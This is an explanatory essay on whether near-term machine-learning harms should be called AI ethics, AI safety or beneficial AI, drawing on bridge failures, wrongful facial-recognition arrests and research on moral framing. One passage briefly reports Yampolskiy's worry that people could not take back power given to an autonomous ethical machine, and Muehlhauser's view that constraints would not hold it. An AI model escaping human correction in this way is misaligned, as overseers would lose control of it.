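# Should near-term harms from machine learning be called AI ethics, AI safety or beneficial AI?

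## What does the proposal say, and what do the terms mean?

AI ethics, AI safety and beneficial AI are three names for work on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people and how to stop it from harming them. Their meanings overlap, and researchers, companies and governments disagree about which one should cover the harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and wrongful arrests.

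In *Does AI Ethics Have a Bad Name?*, published in Forbes on 7 March 2019, Chace (2019) suggested that people who work on near-term harms from machine learning should stop calling their field "AI ethics" and speak of "beneficial AI" and "AI safety" instead. Calum Chace writes and lectures about AI and, according to his website, *The AI Guy*, co-founded a think tank on the future of jobs in 2017.

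Chace called the work itself important and described its aims as reducing bias in the data behind automated decisions, making governments and technology companies respect privacy, and making AI systems transparent enough for others to check them for bias and other harm. Bias can enter a system without anyone intending it. Peter Asaro's essay *The Rise of AI Ethics*, in Public Seminar, gives the example of a program that learns from past salaries to propose pay for new employees. Employers have tended to pay women less than men and women of colour less than white women. If the program can identify a candidate's sex and race, it may continue this pattern and offer some candidates less than others with the same qualifications.

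### The argument in six steps

Chace's case for the new names runs as follows.

1. AI is a technology. Like nuclear fission, electricity and fire, it is powerful and can do both good and harm. Nobody speaks of "fire ethics" or "electricity ethics", so why should there be an "AI ethics"?
2. The name may mislead outsiders. They may think that it credits the AI with moral agency, the capacity to act rightly or wrongly, when that capacity belongs to the people who develop the system. Chace described the AI of 2019 as superhuman at a few things, such as chess and Go, and useless at everything else. To call such a system a moral agent made no more sense to him than to call a car or a rock one.
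3. The name may also spoil debate inside the field, which Chace thought the more serious danger. People will always disagree about how best to get the benefits of AI and limit its harms. Someone who believes that the subject is ethics, and not what works best, may start to see opponents as wicked where they are only mistaken, and may then stop listening to them.
4. Engineers elsewhere do not treat safety as a separate subject. A bridge designer does not finish her design and then consider how to keep the bridge from falling down. Standing up in all foreseeable circumstances is one of the design criteria, and there is no discipline of "bridge ethics".
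5. In the same way, an AI system that has harmful effects is simply a badly designed AI system.
6. Researchers who study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, already call their protective work "AI safety". People who work on shorter-term problems could make the same move.

Chace's remarks about fire, moral agency and righteousness concern the word "ethics" and its effect on the people who hear or use it. The bridge comparison concerns the harms themselves. It leads to what can be called the design-defect argument, that a harmful AI system is a badly designed one, so preventing harm is part of engineering. A reader could agree that the word "ethics" makes disputes bitter but deny that every harmful system is badly designed, or hold the reverse. The later sections therefore test the steps one at a time.

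Chace put most of this tentatively, writing that the confusion "may" exist and that a change of name "might" help. He did not define either replacement name or explain how the work would divide between them.

### Three names

AI ethics is research and advocacy on what the people who build and use AI owe to those it affects. Its central concerns are fairness, privacy, accountability and justice. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, trace the field to empirical studies of systems already in use. One of their examples is a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that the error rates of face-analysis software vary with combinations of traits such as sex and skin colour. Researchers in this tradition call their approach sociotechnical because they look for the source of a harm in the people and institutions around a system as well as in its software.

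According to Asaro, the earliest work in AI ethics dealt with abstract philosophical problems, such as whether programmers could make a computer reach ethical decisions and whether a sufficiently complex system should have rights. He suspects that the name "AI ethics" may be wrong, but his reason differs from Chace's. Many of the field's concerns are matters of social value or justice, he says, and "ethics" suggests the conduct of individuals. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, counts philosophy, law, political theory, computer science and the social sciences among the disciplines that contribute to the field. He also argues that some criticisms of AI ethics fail because the critic judges one kind of work by the goals of another. Chace could be making that mistake, since he describes only the work on bias, privacy and transparency.

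AI safety is work on preventing harm from AI systems. Some people use the term more narrowly, only for harm from highly capable systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define the broad sense precisely and call it the Safety Conception. On their definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, so a project to reduce bias in hiring software is a safety project. They contrast this with the Catastrophic Conception, under which AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, and the Engineering Conception, under which it is a branch of safety engineering. Under the Engineering Conception, safety projects are distinguished by their method, which is to identify the hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and then find ways to reduce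 the total risk.

Red-teaming is typical safety work on current systems. Testers pose as malicious users and try to get a model to produce harmful output, such as hate speech or instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Debate, a technique from the narrower tradition, is meant for a future in which AI systems know more than the people who supervise them. The supervisor cannot tell directly whether an answer is right, so she watches the system defend it against another system, often a copy of itself, and judges which one won.

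Chace's last step works only if people accept the wide reading of "AI safety" rather than the narrow one. The AGI researchers whose vocabulary he admired used the term for their own concerns about future systems, and he wanted to extend it to present-day bias and privacy. He had some precedent in an influential 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the agenda, which tied the field to harmful behaviour arising from "poor design" of real-world systems, a phrase close to Chace's own.

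Even the wide reading of "AI safety" leaves out part of AI ethics. Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan, and the bank tells her what change in her circumstances would have altered the result. The explanation helps her understand the decision and perhaps contest it, but it doesn't necessarily make the software less likely to harm the next applicant. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place some work of this kind outside AI safety, along with questions about who may legitimately hold power over others and about justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed.

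Beneficial AI is AI judged by whether it does people good as well as by whether it avoids harm. Research on how technology could create new forms of political representation would fit the phrase. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give such research as an example of work that falls outside AI safety because it promotes human flourishing. When Chace proposed the phrase for the harms of 2019, some people already used it for the most distant risk. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, had used "beneficial AI research" in a commentary on whether people would survive the arrival of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human.

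### Which harms are near-term?

Near-term harms are harms that deployed AI systems already cause or are about to cause. This definition covers both harms, which have already happened, and risks, which lie ahead. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, want writers to keep the two apart. They say researchers and companies confuse them, and cite a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. A missing fail-safe is a risk, because it injures nobody until something goes wrong. Three cases of harm that has already occurred show how varied the category is.

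The first is a wrongful imprisonment. In 2025 detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars. Facial recognition software pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, and an investigator who looked at her driving licence and social media pictures thought that she matched. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint that July while she was looking after four children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, and was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer obtained bank records that placed her more than 1,200 miles from the crime. Thubron's *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her* reported that she lost her home, her car and her dog. Police have since acknowledged errors in the investigation, and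 Lipps is seeking $10 million, according to Lacsina's *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Detroit agreed to pay Robert Williams $300,000 for his wrongful arrest in 2020 and stopped making arrests based on facial recognition alone.

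Thubron also mentions a high school student whom police surrounded because an AI system mistook his bag of Doritos for a gun. The system was clearly wrong, and the danger came from how quickly and forcefully police responded.

Silva and Oduro's third case, taken from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, is a health algorithm already in use that referred too few Black patients. An unequal referral rate, unlike a wrongful arrest, can't be seen in one person's life. It appears only when someone compares many patients, so much research on near-term harm consists of auditing and counting.

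### The trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

Chace's sixth step contrasts AGI research with "shorter-term AI challenges", and many writers draw a similar line between near-term and long-term issues. They count issues like privacy, algorithmic bias and self-driving car accidents as near-term, and the consequences of AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence as long-term. The line has also come to separate two groups of people. Some in the near-term group have called the long-term worries an overblown distraction, while some in the long-term group have replied that their problems are far bigger than everyone else's.

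Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that the distinction between near- and long-term issues treats four separate choices about what to study as one. Each choice is a matter of degree.

| Dimension | What "near-term" tends to mean | What "long-term" tends to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI systems of today | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further into the future |
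| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Uncertain and speculative problems |
| Extremity | Effects at any scale | Effects of particularly large scale |

Writers often switch dimensions in the middle of a definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of a guide by Miles Brundage, which defines near-term issues by time, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Chace's contrast has the same fault, because "AGI" refers to what a system can do and "shorter-term" to when a problem arises.

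The mixture hides whole areas of research. For example, today's algorithms could entrench an injustice so deeply that it lasts for generations. That would be a long-term impact of near-term capabilities, so a researcher who sorts all work as either near-term or long-term has no category for it. The mixture also leads people to talk past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. He cited a survey in which few experts expected such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's claim did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and how feasible it was to work on the danger now.

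They recommend saying which dimension one means. The definition of near-term harms given above specifies only that the system is in use and that the harm has begun or is about to begin. It does not specify how long the harm lasts or how many people it reaches. It also leaves open how capable the system is, because a very advanced system can cause near-term harm as soon as someone deploys it.

### Three questions in one dispute

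People who argue over these names are often answering different questions. One is which word describes the harms correctly. Chace's bridge comparison is relevant to this question. If every harmful system is badly designed, "safety" is an accurate label and "ethics" puts the fault in the wrong place. One clear case of harm from a well-designed system would count against him on this point.

A separate question is which word leads to better work. The worry about righteous disputes bears on this question, as does much of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument. They want a concept of AI safety to explain what makes the standard research programmes one field and to help reduce the harm that AI causes. On their account, a concept affects harm indirectly, by influencing which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult. Evidence on this question would have to come from what researchers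 and officials do under each name, not from dictionary definitions.

Another question is which term wins support from funders, politicians, companies and the public. Pownall and Kanayama observe that people often use "AI safety", "AI ethics" and "AI governance" interchangeably. They think this leaves decision-makers unsure whether to concentrate on discriminatory hiring software or on an AI system that escapes human control. Asaro, though, thinks the best explanation for the success of the term "AI ethics" is that different groups gave it different meanings to suit their own interests, despite its overall incoherence. If he is right, a term can gather support partly because it is vague.

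## Does the word "ethics" mislead people about harm from AI?

Chace made three complaints about the word "ethics": technologies such as fire and electricity have no ethics of their own, the name makes AI look like a moral agent, and it tempts people to treat their opponents as wicked. The history of other technologies can settle the first complaint. The other two are about how people react to the word, so testing them requires evidence of those reactions.

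### Do other technologies have an ethics?

Two later writers have made the point about fire and electricity with sharper examples. *The problem of AI ethics* (2024), by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, starts with a scandal at the UK Post Office. In the late 1990s the Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system for its counters built by Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon produced cash shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted the self-employed people who ran its branches for theft. Evans counts close to a thousand convictions over 15 years and at least four suicides. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves. Some people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about the bugs, but staff of both organisations testified in court that the system worked and that only theft could explain the shortfalls.

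Evans points out that nobody responded by calling for "Database Ethics" or for a regulator of SQL, the database query language. He blames Fujitsu, the Post Office and courts that did not test the evidence, and he says the failure was refusing to admit the bugs. Rules for databases would not have addressed any of this. He calls them "the wrong level of abstraction", and thinks the same of an ethics or a law for AI as a whole. People will use AI to process parole applications, grant mortgages, mark school tests and shape wind turbine blades, and these uses raise different problems that call for different experts. He compares AI to cars. No single department or law deals with all of the issues cars raise, such as how General Motors treats its dealers, collision standards, congestion charges, teenage drunk drivers and the security of oil supplies.

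Evans is right that Horizon did not call for an ethics of databases, but almost everything he condemns is human conduct, above all concealment and false testimony. Although better engineering could have removed some of the bugs, it could not have made anyone tell a court about the rest. Preventing another Horizon therefore requires asking what Fujitsu's engineers and the Post Office's lawyers owed to the people on trial, which is an ethical question. Chace would also not want to accept everything that follows from Evans's argument about abstraction. If AI is too mixed a category for one ethics, it is too mixed for one kind of safety, since testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm has very little to do with testing an AI system that designs drugs.

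Kieron O'Hara, an emeritus fellow at the University of Southampton, observes in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* (2026) that there are no ethics of differential equations, printing or hammers. He attributes the growth of AI ethics to incentives. Ethicists enjoy advisory committees, and established companies may welcome ethical codes that raise costs for new competitors. He argues that many of the field's problems belong elsewhere. He considers bias a practical matter, because a developer who cannot get unbiased data can anticipate the likely faults and adjust the algorithm. He assigns privacy to data protection law. He regards carbon emissions and widening inequality as serious, but says they extend so far beyond AI that guidelines for AI cannot deal with them.

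O'Hara treats bias much as Chace does. He holds that biases nobody designed matter less ethically, because they are statistical anomalies without much social significance. The health algorithm that referred too few Black patients is a counterexample. Nobody designed its bias, but the bias followed an existing inequality in who gets medical care.

O'Hara also keeps the word "ethics", but he wants the field to cover less. He counts some problems as ethical, such as chatbots' false output ending up in the training data of their successors. He also places ethics in the character of individual developers, who may face pressure to put a model's power before its reliability. He recommends starting AI ethics from the literature on virtue and responsible AI.

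Some technologies do have an ethics. Nuclear fission is one of Chace's own comparisons, and the political scientist Joseph Nye published *Nuclear Ethics* in 1986. Philosophers were writing about computer ethics by the 1980s. Bioethics, which covers medicine and biology, includes consent to experiments, the allocation of donor organs and genetic testing, a range about as broad as Evans's list of uses for AI. Much of modern research ethics goes back to the Belmont Report of 1978, which a US commission wrote after the public learned that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis for decades. The report set out three principles for research on human subjects: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Ratti describes such principles as deliberately general, so that people can agree on them while they argue about particular cases.

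Medicine and nuclear weapons have their own fields of ethics, while hammers do not. One plausible reason is that such fields develop where specialists make decisions for people who cannot easily check or refuse those decisions. A patient depends on a doctor's judgement in this way, but someone who owns a hammer doesn't depend on its maker's judgement each time he hits a nail. On this account, software that scores loan applicants is more like the doctor than the hammer.

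### Is there a "bridge ethics"?

Chace concluded that bridge design needs no separate ethics because designers treat safety as one of their design criteria, but civil engineers came to a different conclusion.

On 29 August 1907 the southern arm of the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction, killing 75 workers. The engineers had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without working out the extra weight correctly, and they had allowed unusually high stresses in the steel. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, supervised the job from New York. In 1906 he learned that the bridge would weigh more than the calculations assumed, but decided it was still strong enough. He had earlier resisted a proposal that a government engineer check his specifications.

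In August 1907 inspectors noticed that some of the large compression members near the bottom of the structure were bending. The engineers argued for weeks about whether the bends were new. Cooper telegraphed that no more load should go on the bridge, but he sent the message to the contractor's office in Pennsylvania, and nobody stopped the work in Quebec before the collapse that afternoon.

The bridge was badly designed, as one would expect from Chace's argument. But the defect survived because Cooper could refuse to have his work checked and because nobody on the site stopped work when the steel began to bend. A Canadian royal commission attributed the collapse to errors of judgement by Cooper and by Peter Szlapka, the contractor's chief designer.

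Civil engineers developed codes of ethics gradually, and it is hard to say how much the Quebec Bridge disaster contributed. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted its first code in 1914. That code dealt mainly with an engineer's duties to clients and other engineers, such as not competing unfairly for their work. The society did not put the safety, health and welfare of the public first until the 1970s. In Canada, the engineering professor Herbert Haultain proposed an oath for new engineers in 1922, and Rudyard Kipling wrote the ceremony. Since 1925, Canadian engineers who take the oath have received an iron or steel ring to wear on the little finger. According to legend, the first rings came from the wreck of the bridge. Historians have found no good evidence for this, but engineers still connect the oath with the disaster.

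The American Society of Civil Engineers' current code, adopted in 2020, ranks an engineer's duties to society, the natural and built environment, the profession, clients and employers, and peers, in that order. Protecting the health, safety and welfare of the public comes first. Members must also report misconduct that endangers the public, give professional opinions only when they have adequate knowledge, and consider a community's historical, social and cultural needs. This last duty covers more than structural safety, since a sound bridge can still harm the people who live beside it.

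So "bridge ethics" exists, under the name of engineering ethics. The design criteria set the load that a bridge must carry, while the ethics covers what an engineer should do when a client wants to skip a check or when she discovers her own mistake. The comparison does support Chace on a narrower point. Engineering ethics, like medical ethics and legal ethics, is named after the people who have the duties, whereas "AI ethics" is named after the product, which makes it easier to misread.

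### Whose conduct does "AI ethics" concern?

A newcomer could take "AI ethics" to mean the duties of the people who make and use AI, or the morals of the AI itself. Researchers work on both. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed machine ethics, robot ethics, machine morals, computational ethics and several similar names for research on increasingly advanced machines. Much of that research was about which moral convictions to build into them.

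Ratti distinguishes three kinds of AI ethics by how the words "AI" and "ethics" relate. In one, which he calls "ethics and AI", researchers start from commitments that a society already holds and ask whether a system's outputs or purposes conflict with them. They might ask, for example, whether people have a right to an explanation when software rejects their mortgage application. Answering that question requires little knowledge of how the software works, and it is up to banks and regulators to act on the answer.

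"Ethics in AI" is work on the system itself. People who do it regard unfair or intrusive outputs as design failures, much as Chace does. They change the training data, the learning procedure or the measure of success until the system reflects a chosen commitment. This work includes research on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values.

"Ethics of AI" concerns how an AI system and a practice such as medicine or education change each other. Ratti's example is again the health algorithm, which used past spending on a patient as a sign of how ill the patient was. That works only for people who could get to a doctor. Someone who studied the algorithm without studying the patients' circumstances would have had trouble seeing the fault.

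Of these, only "ethics in AI" deals with the machine's conduct, and even there people make the moral choices. Ratti gives the case of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of discriminating against Black defendants, and its maker, Northpointe, denied this. Northpointe relied on a measure called calibration, under which a given risk score should mean the same likelihood of reoffending for defendants of every race. ProPublica relied on predictive equality, under which defendants who do not reoffend should be equally likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk, whatever their race. Nothing in the program could show which measure was right, so Northpointe had to choose one and was responsible for that choice.

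People who work in AI ethics do not seem to confuse the machine with the people behind it. Chace noted that many of them get angry when people treat robots as persons, as when Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia. He found it ironic that they use a name that invites the same mistake. But their anger is also evidence that they don't make the mistake themselves, so the name could mislead only outsiders.

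Yampolskiy's objection sounds similar, but he was opposing machine ethics in the strict sense, the attempt to build machines that decide for themselves what is right. He argued that people disagree about ethics, so no single code could satisfy humanity as a whole, and that a machine that matched human moral performance would sometimes act immorally. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he added that people could neither punish such a machine nor take back the power they had given it. He wanted engineers to treat an AI system as a product, with the maker's liability as the only concern. A drone makes an ethical decision if it chooses whom to shoot, but not if it finds possible targets and waits for a human to give the order.

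Chace worried that the word "ethics" would make outsiders imagine a moral agent that did not exist, while Yampolskiy worried that researchers would build such an agent. Yampolskiy's whole argument is compatible with studying what companies owe to the people their systems affect. He also kept using the vocabulary of ethics. A section of his chapter is titled "AGI Research Is Unethical", and in it he proposes review boards for AI research like those in medicine.

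Values also returned to the safety programme. Muehlhauser thought that machine ethics and safety engineering complemented each other, because constraints would not hold a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence unless it also wanted what people want. Yampolskiy replied that such a machine could never be safe. Yet in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox base safety engineering on "maximizing for what humans value" and challenge researchers to develop systems with human-friendly values.

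We would have to ask outsiders to learn whether they take "AI ethics" to mean the morals of machines. The nearest evidence is about blame. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they did not suspect the algorithm of prejudice. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible. This danger is nearly the opposite of the one Chace described, because people overlook the company's wrongdoing when they see none in the machine. The word "ethics" might even help if it reminded them that somebody chose to use the algorithm.

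The complaint about agency works better against the adjective in "ethical AI". *Ethical AI*, an essay on Springer Nature's community site for researchers, argues that the phrase shifts responsibility to the product and obscures the role of the people who chose the training data or approved the release. Buyers ask a vendor whether its AI is ethical when they should ask who audited the data, who is liable for a discriminatory result and what remedy the injured person has. The essay proposes judging systems by engineering standards, such as accuracy and robustness, and people by ethical ones. That would address Chace's worry about agency and keep the word "ethics" for people.

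In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, the philosopher Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, makes a related criticism of people who condemn AI. He coined "us-washing" for the habit of blaming AI in order to look innocent oneself. He recalls a notice on the back of a railway station's cash register that told staff to smile when they gave change. He thinks nobody should be surprised that humans, having invented smiling on demand, went on to invent chatbots that commiserate with the bereaved. He proposes a more honest ethics that also examines people's own conduct.

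### Does the name make people righteous?

Psychologists have found effects like those Chace feared. According to Ohio State University's *To strengthen an opinion simply say it is based on morality*, Andrew Luttrell and colleagues told people that their opinions were moral, and that label alone made them more likely to act on those opinions and harder to persuade to change them.

*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on opinions about technologies of the kind that AI ethics deals with. More than 4,700 American participants read about either crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. Some read a message opposing the technology for moral reasons, such as harm, bias or loss of liberty. Others read a message opposing it for practical reasons, such as high cost and inefficiency. A control group read only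 a neutral description. The moral and practical messages turned people against the technology to about the same degree. But the moral messages also strengthened people's sense that the issue was a matter of fundamental right and wrong, by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations. The practical messages weakened it by 0.10 to 0.20, though the smallest of those effects may be due to chance.

In the third experiment, participants also played a game for real money in which they could strike a deal about the algorithm with someone who took the opposite side. Compared with the control group, those who had read the moral message conceded slightly less, by 0.16 standard deviations, and those who had read the practical message conceded about as much.

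These results support the idea that moral language makes people less willing to compromise, and they suggest that practical arguments can persuade just as well. They do not show that calling a field "ethics" has the same effect. The participants read a full message with reasons and an example, whereas "AI ethics" is a two-word label that specialists probably stop noticing. The participants were also members of the public who spent a few minutes on the subject, while Chace was writing about people who had made it their career.

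The public has come to see AI in more moral terms, but the timing does not suggest that the name "AI ethics" is the cause. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, which found AI slightly more moralised than genetically modified food and vaccines. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, when the name was already several years old.

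The same researchers also surveyed Americans about particular uses of AI for a preprint, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. The summary on Marginal Revolution words the condition as "safe and beneficial", the two ideas that Chace wanted to put in place of "ethics". Renaming the field is therefore unlikely to soften these people's opposition.

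There is little testimony from practitioners on this question. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore*, a commentator who admires the field's aims sympathises with readers who feel an "instinctive dislike" of the label. He had stopped quoting the field's leading figures because he found them hostile to anyone who disagreed even slightly. He also quotes Kristian Lum, a researcher prominent in the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness, who warned colleagues that they would lose their credibility if they kept calling language models snake oil after the public had seen how powerful the models were.

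Chace predicted this behaviour. But the commentator remembered no such hostility a couple of years earlier, when the field had the same name. He attributed the hostility to frustration at going unheard and to the success of ChatGPT, which had undercut some of the ethicists' arguments. His essay is one man's impression, and he names none of the people whose manners he criticises.

The word "safety" may keep a discussion calmer than "ethics" does while people talk about failure rates and costs, but it may lose that advantage once somebody names victims and culprits. Safety is about preventing harm, and talk of harm can itself be moral talk. In the first experiment by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, the message built on words like "harm", "misuse" and "damage" raised moral conviction by 0.24 standard deviations, somewhat more than the message about liberty did. However, readers of the moral and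 the practical messages both came to see more risk in the technology, but those who read the moral message also felt more anger and disgust. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt (2018) also argue in *Attitude moralization* that moral conviction probably is not rooted in perceptions of harm. People who use the word "safety" have still been hostile to one another, judging by the insults exchanged between those who worry about present harms and those who worry about superintelligence.

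A dispute does not always need calm. Kodapanakkal and colleagues acknowledge that moral conviction makes people more likely to take part in politics and collective action, which a campaigner for better treatment may want. Chace assumed that people in the field share the same aims and disagree about methods, and in that case it is foolish to call an opponent wicked. But some of the people in the Horizon affair knew about the bugs and let the prosecutions go on, so it would be too kind to call them mistaken.

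### Ethics washing and principles without enforcement

Another objection to the word is that organizations can use it to look responsible without changing their conduct, a practice called ethics washing. Harcourt compares it to "a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor". Organizations usually do this by publishing principles. According to *Ethical AI*, institutions adopt a document of principles, hold a launch event and then treat the question of accountability as settled, so the phrase "ethical AI" becomes an "institutional alibi".

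The scholar Luke Munn argued in a 2023 article, *The uselessness of AI ethics*, that ethical principles for AI are too abstract to mean much and too far from practice, and that companies face no consequences for ignoring them. Ratti replies that such critics expect principles to work like rules. A rule settles a case, whereas people have to weigh principles against each other. He compares principles to a constitution, which gives general direction and leaves a community to work out the detailed standards. He thinks critics who complain that a principle doesn't tell an engineer what to do are judging "ethics and AI" by the goals of "ethics in AI".

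That answers the charge of vagueness well, but not the charge that nothing happens to those who ignore the principles. Courts enforce a constitution. The principles of the Belmont Report changed medical research largely because US regulations require an ethics board to approve studies on human subjects. Engineering codes are enforced too, since a US state licensing board can take away an engineer's licence. Most companies' AI principles have no comparable enforcement.

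Ratti acknowledges the problem inside companies, where staff who work on ethics must persuade colleagues to accept limits that may reduce profits. He mentions Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until she left in December 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

Bioethics and engineering ethics use the same word and have had real effects, so the fault lies with the lack of enforcement. The word could still make ethics washing easier, though. O'Hara points out that the law does not require anyone to be ethical. Legislators do require many products to be safe, and a company that calls a dangerous product safe may have to answer for it in court. That gives "safety" an advantage over "ethics", but only where a law backs it. A company can drop a voluntary safety pledge as easily as a statement of ethical principles.

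## How does the argument for treating harms as design defects work?

Chace made his case about harm in a few sentences about a bridge. The design-defect argument, written out in full, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A system has requirements, which are stated conditions that it must meet to count as working.
2. Avoiding foreseeable harm is one of those requirements.
3. If a system fails a requirement because of choices its designers made, it has a design defect.
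4. So when a system does foreseeable harm because of its design, the harm is a defect, and preventing it is ordinary engineering.

Chace wrote that a bridge must stand in all foreseeable circumstances, but he dropped the word "foreseeable" when he turned to AI and called any system with harmful effects badly designed. That is too strong, because designers can't always foresee a harm. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State broke up in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of the wind but, like most engineers of the time, had not considered that wind could make a light, narrow deck twist until it tore apart. Engineers now test models of long bridges in wind tunnels, so a designer who repeated the mistake would have no excuse. What a designer can foresee depends on what the profession has recorded. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward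 a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, report on a 2023 workshop whose participants thought that AI lacks such a record. They want databases of incidents that link each kind of system to the harms it tends to cause.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. The person who commissions a bridge and the people who cross it all want it to stand, but many AI systems judge people who did not buy them. An agency that orders software to detect benefit fraud could set requirements for speed and money recovered but none for false accusations, and the software could meet them all while accusing innocent people. The second premise holds for that software only if somebody insists that the requirements include the interests of the accused. Engineers can work out how to meet such a requirement, but the reason for adopting it has to come from law, professional duty or ethics, so the argument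 relies on an ethical judgement that it does not defend.

### Responsibility, timing and repair

Under this argument, the people who designed and released a harmful system are responsible for the harm, as they would be for a faulty boiler. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds a model and another uses it. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, the software engineer Jeffrey Snover places it on the people who build the finished system. He compares an AI model to a hard disk, which is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. A hospital that keeps its patient records on one disk has an unsafe system, but copying them across three distant data centres makes the system much safer, even with the same kind of disk. Likewise, he isn't worried about a model that can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog", but he would be if the same model recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room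 with no doctor to check them.

Snover thinks engineers who wait for someone to certify a model as safe are neglecting their own job. But he concedes that an AI model, unlike a disk, does not come with measured failure rates, so engineers do not know exactly what to design around. That seems a good reason to leave part of the responsibility with the model's maker, who is usually best placed to measure the failures.

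Treating harms as design defects also means addressing them earlier. Safety engineers hold that identifying hazards does not make a system safe, and that considering safety from the start avoids expensive changes later. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) restates this view for safety systems that include AI. By the time of an ethics review just before launch, the developers have already chosen the data and the goal, and may have signed the contract.

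On this view, a fix is a change to the system or to how people use it that measurably reduces the harm. Withdrawing the system counts as a fix, and is sometimes the only one that will work, but publishing a statement of principles does not count. However, a fix protects only the people whom the system affects afterwards. A bank that repairs its loan software has done nothing for the applicants it wrongly refused, and it cannot work out what it owes them through engineering alone.

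### The version from inside AI ethics

Some researchers in AI ethics have reached a similar position from their own evidence. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that many deployed AI systems do not work, and that people debating AI ethics wrongly assume these systems do.

Raji and colleagues find that people in several well-known debates assume AI systems work. Researchers who ask how much accuracy to give up for fairness assume the original model was accurate. Advocates of a right to explanation want a company to tell a rejected applicant how to do better next time, which helps only if the model measures something real. Auditors of hiring software mainly check whether it selects people from protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for others, and rarely check whether it predicts who would do the job well. Raji and colleagues say that people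 can weigh the drawbacks and benefits of a product that works, but a product that doesn't work should not be on the market.

They selected 283 cases, dating from 2012 to 2021, from a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. In each case, a technology presented as AI or data-driven had caused harm by failing. They sorted the failures into four classes.

| Class of failure | What goes wrong | An example |
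|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No system could do the job, because the necessary data do not exist or have no real connection with the thing predicted | Software that claims to detect criminality from a face |
| Engineering failure | Developers choose an unsuitable design, carry it out badly or leave out a safety feature | Idaho's formula for limiting disability support, whose makers had to discard two-thirds of their records as faulty |
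| Failure after deployment | The system meets conditions, attackers or uses that its makers did not plan for | Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's facial recognition searches on unsuitable images |
| Communication failure | Sellers or developers overstate what the system can do | ScaleFactor, a company that advertised AI bookkeeping while accountants did most of the work by hand |

The Idaho case fits Chace's argument best. The state used the formula to set how much help people with developmental and intellectual disabilities could receive, and some of them reported sudden, drastic cuts. Officials at first refused to explain the calculation because it was a trade secret. The flaws were plain once a lawsuit forced them to disclose it. The staff who heard appeals had been unable to help because they thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result. Raji and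 colleagues count the lack of a working appeals process as a missing safety feature, like the missing failsafe on a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that people could accidentally switch off with a wave of the hand.

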